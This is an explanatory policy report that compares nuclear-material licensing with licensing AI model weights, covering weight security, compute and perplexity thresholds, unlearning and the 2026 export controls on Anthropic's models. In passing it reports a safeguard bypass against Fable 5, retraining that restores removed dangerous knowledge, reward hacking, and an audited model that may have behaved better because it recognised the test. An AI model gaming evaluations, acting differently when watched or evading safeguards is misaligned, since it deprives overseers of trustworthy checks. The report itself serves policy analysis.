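RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Since no single measure is enough, it defined five levels of security, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Passwords, access logs, ordinary cloud security |
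| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, monitored copies, managed keys |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Approval by several people, software that resists copying |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | Confidential computing, hardware caps on output |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, rigorous device inspections |

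The levels are cumulative. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four, and level 5 requires eight, so a thief who defeats one layer still has to defeat the others.

The specialists largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and disagreed more as the levels rose. A few thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. The levels are therefore informed judgements, much less certain than the NRC's gram limits. An inspector can weigh uranium to find a plant's category, but can only estimate which hackers a server would withstand.

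In 2024 RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach level 5.

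### How secure are the leading developers?

According to the August 2026 commentary, Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers that chain together previously unknown software flaws, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand them.

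Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including caps on outgoing traffic, approval by two people for access to them, a rule that only listed programs can run, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful accounts. It redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. That is sensible, since a published weakness would help a thief, but outsiders cannot judge the controls properly as a result, whereas an inspector with a legal right to see the unredacted text could.

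According to Faisal's account, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

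The objection is reasonable, because an assessor who cannot see a company's systems may overlook its best defences. But Anthropic itself says it cannot stop determined state attackers, so it is not at level 4 or 5 even if the reviewers missed some of its defences.

OpenAI and Google have published fewer details that outsiders can compare. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for models that OpenAI considers highly capable but does not tie that security to a RAND level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Its 2025 editions recommend roughly level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These are targets and do not show which level Google's servers meet.

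Anthropic also expects keeping the weights secure to get harder. It keeps adding data centres run by different companies, some with weaker security than others, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond. Stealing the weights could also become more attractive by comparison as developers check customers more carefully and make it harder to learn from a model's answers.

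### Leaks so far

By 2024, RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

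In both cases, the developer had deliberately given copies to outsiders, and the copies spread from there without a break-in. Mistral had marked its copy with a watermark, a hidden pattern that can identify the recipient. A watermark may help a company trace a leak and discourage others from leaking, but it doesn't recover the leaked file.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer's own servers. This is only mildly reassuring, because most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. National security experts also told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A theft of weights would be especially hard to notice because the thief would take a copy and leave the original in place.

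A developer that keeps custody of its model's weights can cut off unauthorized users. In April 2026, Anthropic had a breach in which contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks they could use models including Mythos Preview, an early version of the model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of discovering it, and could do so because the contractors had only remote access and never reached the weights. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the models.

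The permanence of a leak makes the number of holders very important. Suppose each company holding a model has a 2% chance of losing it in any year, independently of the others. If five companies hold it for five years, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

With one holder, it would be about 10%. The 2% is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern. A theft from one of five uranium plants would give the thieves one batch of material, and the other four plants would still be worth guarding. But one leak of a model onto the open internet makes everyone else's security for that model pointless. This is a good reason for a licence to limit how many organisations hold a copy, as well as setting security conditions for each, as the 2025 US rule did for copies abroad.

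### Guards, vetting and the two-person rule

Physical security carries over much better than accounting does. A locked door helps prevent theft whether or not the theft would leave the original in place. Thiergart and colleagues borrow heavily from US rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, and the result looks a lot like the regime for highly enriched uranium.

| | HEU in a US Category I plant | Weights under the draft level 5 standard |
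|---|---|---|
| Working alone | At least two authorised people present | At least two authorised people present |
| Vetting | Federal background investigation | Company checks, including interviews with the person and their referees |
| Building | Three barriers, usually with a vault | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, with windows only if safety codes require them |
| Response | Armed team on site | Guards reach an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material |
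| Stray signals | No equivalent | Shielding against radio and power-line eavesdropping |

The two-person rule also has a digital version. A computer can be set to run a sensitive command only after a second person approves it, and the draft requires at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A split key enforces the same rule mathematically. Both methods fail if the two people collude, as does the two-person rule at a uranium plant.

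Searching people is less useful for protecting weights than for protecting HEU. HEU is radioactive, so a detector at the gate can pick it up, but a drive containing stolen weights looks like any other drive. RAND's stricter security levels therefore ban all unauthorised devices. A ban is cruder than a search for one material, but guards can enforce it without knowing what is on anyone's drive.

Weights, unlike uranium, can also be stolen over the internet, where guards at the building cannot stop the thief. In 2024, RAND did not think standard commercial products and methods could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. The draft standard therefore cuts the protected network off from the outside world entirely. Within that network, the machines that hold weights are kept in separate enclosures, each within a single building and with a physical cap on outgoing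 data. Anything too large for the cap has to be moved on an encrypted drive.

Isolating the network would be very inconvenient. Developers who train one model across several sites would have to move data by courier, and the draft acknowledges that such training might become impossible. A model on an isolated network also can't serve the public. The draft's main case is a company that uses its best model internally to do AI research, for which isolation might be worth the inconvenience. A company that makes its money from an API would have to accept weaker custody for the models it sells.

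A private company most needs the state's help with vetting staff. Nuclear plants can rely on a federal investigation of their staff. An AI company can interview applicants and their referees, but it normally has no access to intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are enough against a foreign spy service. They suggest that companies might need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law.

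A possession licence could fill that gap by giving licensees access to government vetting in return for inspection. But AI companies recruit worldwide, and many excellent researchers might fail a security check, or refuse one, for reasons unrelated to their honesty. The licence would also have to cover cloud companies, because vetting only the developer's employees would miss the technicians who maintain the machines.

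## Can a threshold separate dangerous models as enrichment separates dangerous materials?

A licence to hold, export or publish model weights would cover only models above some threshold, so officials need a way to identify them. For uranium and lithium, they measure the share of one isotope. For models, lawmakers have mostly used the number of operations in training, but that number is already becoming a less reliable measure of what models can do.

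### What a sample settles

Isotopic share is a physical property, so it is easy to check. An inspector puts a small sample through a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, and reads the isotope's percentage. If the owner disputes the result, another laboratory can test another sample. Lithium-6 is also stable, so its share will be the same in ten years.

The enrichment level of uranium shows what a plant is for. Ward and colleagues point out that weapons use uranium enriched to more than 95%, far above the level in power-reactor fuel. An inspector who finds 90% uranium at a plant licensed to make reactor fuel has good evidence that something is wrong.

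The threshold for uranium also stays fixed. A better process lets more people enrich it past 20%, but uranium at 4% is useless in a bomb however cheaply they make it.

### Fusion grade and weapons grade

Lithium currently has no such line, because export controls begin just above the natural level. Ward and colleagues propose separating "fusion grade" from "weapons grade" lithium. Fusion-grade material could then travel under lighter rules, perhaps only among countries that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They leave open whether the line should be at 20% or 60%.

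Reactor designers care a great deal about where the enrichment threshold is set. In one helium-cooled design that Ward and colleagues discuss, enriching the lithium to 60% raises tritium production by about 25%. Since a plant has to make roughly 20% more tritium than it burns, that increase could decide whether it can fuel itself. Some solid blankets might need only 30% enrichment, while some liquid lead-lithium designs assume up to 90%. A 60% threshold would suit many of these designs, but a 20% threshold would leave nearly all of them under the strict rules.

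A company could get below the line by dilution. Suppose it has 1 kilogram of lithium at 90% and adds 2.67 kilograms of natural lithium at 7.5%:

(1 × 90% + 2.67 × 7.5%) ÷ 3.67 ≈ 30%

This treats the two isotopes as equally heavy. Counting atoms exactly gives about 32%.

Reversing the mixing requires an enrichment plant, as it does with down-blended uranium. But it would take less enrichment than starting from natural lithium, and how much less depends on where the threshold is set.

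| Line | Natural lithium to add to 1 kg at 90% | Work needed to return to 90%, compared with starting from natural lithium |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.57 kg | 15% |
| 30% | 2.67 kg | 32% |
| 20% | 5.6 kg | 43% |

The last column uses the standard formula for separative work, the usual measure of enrichment effort, and assumes that the plant discards natural lithium once its lithium-6 content falls to 3.5%. If a state bought lithium at 60%, about 85% of the work needed to reach 90% would already be done. That is a strong argument for the lower threshold, which is also the one designers would find hardest to work with.

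An enrichment threshold would also be a weaker guide to danger for lithium than for uranium. In 1954 the United States carried out its most powerful nuclear test, Castle Bravo, with lithium enriched to only about 40%. The Castle Romeo test a few weeks later used natural lithium and still released 11 megatons. Weapon designers want high enrichment because it gives them more tritium from less material, but lithium is useful to them at any enrichment level. A threshold could still help inspectors notice a plant making enriched lithium that no fusion company had ordered.

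Ward and colleagues also suggest lighter rules for enriched lithium contained in another material, though these would not apply to blankets of pure lithium. Their examples are lithium-lead mixtures, solid compounds, and FLiBe, a molten salt containing lithium and beryllium. They compare this to the "de minimis" rule, which reduces controls on a substance when it is part of a larger mixture and hard to extract.

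The idea works better against thieves than against states. A typical lead-lithium alloy has about 16 lithium atoms for every 84 lead atoms, and lead is so heavy that a kilogram of enriched lithium is spread through roughly 180 kilograms of metal. A thief would struggle to carry away a useful amount. A state with a chemical plant would have an easier time, because ordinary chemistry can separate the lithium from the lead without reducing its enrichment.

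### What the operation count measures

Nobody can take a sample of a model and read off how dangerous it is. Training operations became the usual substitute because a developer can estimate them in advance. At six operations per weight for each token, a model with 500 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens of training text needs:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The 2025 US export rule uses that threshold. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use the same figure to decide which models count as frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released in December.

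Officials can apply a count of training computation before training starts, while they can still prevent a dangerous model from existing, and small firms know at once that they are exempt. But the count doesn't directly measure what the trained model can do. Inspectors would have the same problem if they graded uranium by the electricity used to enrich it, which would work only as long as every plant was equally efficient.

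AI developers keep getting more efficient. Anthropic's chief science officer published the figures behind the Chinese report in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Less than two years after US officials set the threshold at that level, above every existing model, it would miss most of Anthropic's new ones. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

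A threshold may still catch the largest models. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so its biggest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computation. He guesses that techniques new in 2026 let developers reach the same ability with about a third of the computation. If he is right and Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer using those techniques could match it with about 10²⁶.

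If developers made a threefold gain every year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall like this:

| Years after the rule | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. At this pace, that would extend its usefulness by about two years, but it would also cover more models that are no longer remarkable.

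The threshold may become outdated more slowly for small developers than for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small laboratory that copied Anthropic's methods might therefore gain much less from them than Anthropic does.

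### Training and thinking that the count misses

The formula of six operations per weight covers only pre-training. Developers now also train models extensively with reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs that score well. The 2025 rule counted the operations used in reinforcement learning too, but as if each added as much ability as a pre-training operation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much later training can matter. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A regulator who judged the base model by its size and training text would have expected the two to be about equally dangerous.

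Training counts exclude the computation a model uses when it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a 500-billion-weight model that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the number used to train it. A user can pay for a hundred times as much reasoning, or run many copies on one problem, and get better results without changing the model's legal classification.

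Kaplan stresses that computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But developers also use it to run experiments and generate training text, so outsiders can learn less than they used to from the total for the final training run.

### Measuring against the best open model

The 2025 rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one would adjust the line automatically, but it has awkward consequences.

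The exemption depends on which models have been published, however dangerous they are. If someone published a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, closed models of similar ability would need no licence. Controlling them might well be pointless, but the threshold would no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones.

The comparison also relies on general benchmarks, and two models with similar scores can differ in the ability that worries regulators. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Moonshot deliberately limited its model's hacking skills and says the model still trails the best closed models at hacking. A regulator who relied on the coding test could exempt a closed model that was better at hacking than any model available to download.

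### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the result of pre-training instead of its cost. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The "loss" is the average of these scores:

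loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, reducing perplexity from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. After this seemingly small drop, at a loss of around 0.76, the models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model has already reached 0.732. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.70, perhaps as early as 2027. He wants developers to agree on limits and not to cross the first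 until their monitoring of AI behaviour has reached a specific milestone.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later and called for safeguards before each step up. Both essays are about limits that developers would accept voluntarily, but a licensing law could use the same number.

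A perplexity limit would stay useful longer than a limit on training operations. A more efficient training method reduces the operations needed to train an equally good predictor, but the perplexity stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, and unlike most benchmarks, it still distinguishes between models once they get good.

A model's loss on code is much less comparable between developers than a laboratory measurement of enrichment, because each developer uses different test code. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this doesn't show that Fable is the better predictor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores vary with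 how each developer divides text into tokens. He also reports a concern from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of test code.

A regulator could fix some of this by writing its own secret test, running it on every model and calculating the loss per character of text instead of per token. It would need access to each model as it stood after pre-training, and it would have to replace the test if the text leaked.

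Choosing the limit would be harder. Physicists can calculate how much uranium a bomb needs at each level of enrichment, including levels nobody has tried. There is no such theory for AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who set the limit at a loss of 0.70 would therefore be guessing what models beyond it could do.

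### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss cannot measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
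|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Moonshot's models would present the same problem, since a test of the base model would barely distinguish K3 from K3.1 Pro. Loss can also fall faster without capability rising faster. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Improvement in capability scores has not sped up to match.

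Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a loss limit. As 机器之心 explains his argument, a developer could change how it winds down pre-training, add a second training objective, or test the model on text formatted differently from what it has seen. Each would make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers never see the loss, so nobody would complain. To look weaker on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its scores, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than one of these changes.

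This has no good parallel in the nuclear rules. To make its uranium look less enriched, a company would have to either lower the enrichment or tamper with the sample.

His remaining objection is that a cap on pre-training would push developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in how one awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task. He cites an automated audit of four Claude models that were trained together after pre-training. On its measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

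That evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. Kaplan acknowledges this. OpenAI has also found contrary evidence that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that developers can use stronger models as monitors too. The objection that perplexity does not detect reinforcement learning is much better supported, and it is enough on its own to rule out perplexity as the only threshold for a licence.

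### Testing the finished model

An alternative is to test what a model can do, which is the closest AI equivalent to sampling nuclear material to measure its enrichment. A capability test reflects the effects of every stage of training, and it can target the particular danger that a licence is meant to address.

However, test results depend on how the test is run. Anthropic measured its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public versions, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. A tester who gives a model better tools or more time to reason will usually get a higher score. A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low one may only mean that the tester did not find the right way to bring it out, a problem that does not arise when a mass spectrometer measures enrichment.

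Tests also become too easy to measure the most capable models. An Anthropic text reposted by 53AI describes a benchmark in which models rerun the analysis behind published papers. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. METR, which measures how long a task models can complete, could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, because its tests did not extend much beyond that length. A regulator who set a licensing threshold at 20 hours might therefore have no way to tell whether a model exceeded it.

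Timing is a drawback too. By the time anyone can test a finished model, the weights exist and somebody could steal them.

| Measure | When officials can know it | Whom they must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopic share | At any time, from a sample | Only the laboratory | No clean break between uses of lithium |
| Training operations | Before training | The developer's records | Ages as methods improve |
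| Best open model | After others publish | Whoever judges that two models match | Ignores how dangerous the open model is |
| Perplexity | After pre-training | The developer, unless officials supply the text | Misses later training |
| Capability tests | After training | The testers | Can miss abilities or run out of range |

Officials can use both measures. They could use a fairly low operation count to decide which developers must secure their weights and submit to testing, then use the test results to decide which models need a licence for release or export. The count would still become outdated, but that would matter less if it were used only to select models for testing. Officials would have to lower it every year or two, preferably without waiting for a new law.

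Kaplan proposes a similar combination. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. A licence would need one, because a developer that scored its own tests would in effect decide whether it needed permission.

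### Can a developer dilute a model?

A uranium company can reduce its legal duties by diluting its material to a lower enrichment. An AI developer might hope to reduce its own duties by removing only the dangerous knowledge from a model.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, to avoid extending what freely available models could do. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, and the released version solved 81%. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

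The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but still left it far more capable than K3, which solved only a third. The model probably kept most of its hacking ability because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find and fix bugs has most of the skills it needs to exploit them. Moonshot could not have removed those skills without ruining the model as a coding assistant, which is what most of its customers want.

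Other dangerous knowledge may be easier to isolate. Details of how to make a particular pathogen more transmissible, for instance, have few uses outside a small field of biology. Developers can leave such material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks, or train the finished model to "unlearn" it.

Unlearning has performed poorly when tested. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then regained 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts in the set, which the retraining had not mentioned. The information had evidently stayed in the weights, and the unlearning had mainly stopped the models from using it.

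Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards afterward. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models of 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. They did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered text. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so the filtering would not stop someone who already had the right documents.

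Retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens also takes little compute, about 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold. That might discourage an amateur, but a criminal group with a few rented chips could retrain it further. The same group would need an enrichment plant to restore diluted uranium.

A filtered model is therefore more like Ward and colleagues' mixtures than like down-blended material. Lithium bound in lead is just as enriched as before and only harder to extract, so any relaxation of controls ought to depend on how hard extraction is. A regulator could treat a filtered model the same way. It could give evaluators a fixed computing budget and some publicly available hacking or biology material, have them try to restore the missing ability, and classify the model by its score afterwards. The evaluators would have to repeat the test as retraining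 methods improved, and if an open-weight model later got a worse result, it would be too late to withdraw it.

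## Can a licence control who uses a model and for what?

An export licence covers the buyer and the purpose as well as the item. The Singapore laboratory in the earlier example would have had to explain what it wanted the lithium-6 for, and it might have needed US consent to pass any on. The US government first tried something similar with AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. The requirement lasted 18 days. To comply at short notice, Anthropic had to cut off all users, including Americans.

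### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend their software.

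Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. According to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

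At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that specified exports now need a licence. Anthropic would need a licence to send either model to "any destination worldwide" or to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

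Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Its own foreign employees lost access too. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to exempt organisations listed in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under control. The Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

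Published accounts differ on some of these dates. HSF Kramer dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, probably because Anthropic gave partners the earlier Mythos Preview that month. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), says the second letter came one week after the first but gives dates two weeks apart. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the public regained access on 30 June, a day earlier than the date Anthropic gives.

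By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quicker warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. Lutnick attributed the end of the controls to an evaluation of "diversion risks", quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Nobody has published the standard that Anthropic had to meet.

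The order probably kept little out of foreign hands. Anthropic says every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company stood to benefit from that result, and officials may have had other evidence. But if Anthropic is right, anyone barred from Fable 5 could have obtained the same code from a weaker model.

### Is an answer an export?

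According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services or serve their purposes.

The second power fits the order badly. It concerns specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the order applied equally to Canadians. Is-informed letters usually name particular customers who may be involved in weapons work, such as certain Chinese chip buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This letter named the product and treated every foreign customer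 as a risk. The Department could argue that users would have evaded a narrower ban by hiding their location or borrowing someone else's account.

The Act requires interagency review and public notice before the government uses the first power to identify an emerging technology. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the Department had taken these steps. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026) contained 12 questions, including what criteria would decide when the controls ended.

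Even with the right procedure, the Department can only license exports, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein says the government might have been trying to control the model's weights, its individual answers, or any use of it. The weights fit export law best, but API users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. On that reading, sending working attack code to a user in Moscow could be an export, but sending a recipe could not. The Department chose to control any use of the model, the broadest of the three options.

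In earlier guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider also didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. A 2011 opinion from the bureau dealt with cloud computing and deemed exports (releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States).

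The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned customers who run a program on the seller's server without downloading it. The Bureau said that "there is no export of software". All three opinions were still on the Bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June 2026, and the industry had relied on them for years.

The opinions give the government some grounds for controlling hosted services. The 2014 opinion adds that providing such a service may involve an export of technology even though no software is exported, and a government lawyer could argue that a detailed answer from an AI model is such an export. Under the 2009 opinion, an American provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. The Bureau could therefore already control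 the use of a hosted service, but only where the provider knew about the use.

The Department may also argue that giving customers access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can train a rival on the model's answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The Bureau also said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. These arguments are convincing for a customer who asks a few questions a day, but less so for a company that sends millions of queries to copy a model. A narrower rule could target such companies.

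The 2025 rule on model weights is still in the regulations, but it would have been little help to the Department in June because it did not restrict remote access. Harvard Law Review says the Department probably could not have used its list of controlled items, but gives the mistaken reason that the rule was rescinded.

### A bill and a lawsuit

Congress has considered closing this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Department control a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network. According to BillTrack50's summary, the access must also pose a serious risk to national security. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

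Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that the Department lacked this power. Its Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, had pointed out that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This is reasonable evidence, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. Even under the bill, the model would still have to be an item that export law covers. Mayer Brown says the Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

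Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June. It was building Fable 5 into software that drafts and manages legal cases, and its developers in Canada lost access, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company argues that no export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud. It also argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and the law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The emergency law bars controls on "informational materials", which Legion says include the model.

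The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. The Department lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, and no court appears to have ruled on the case since. A judge may therefore see nothing left to decide, although courts sometimes hear such cases when the government could easily repeat the action.

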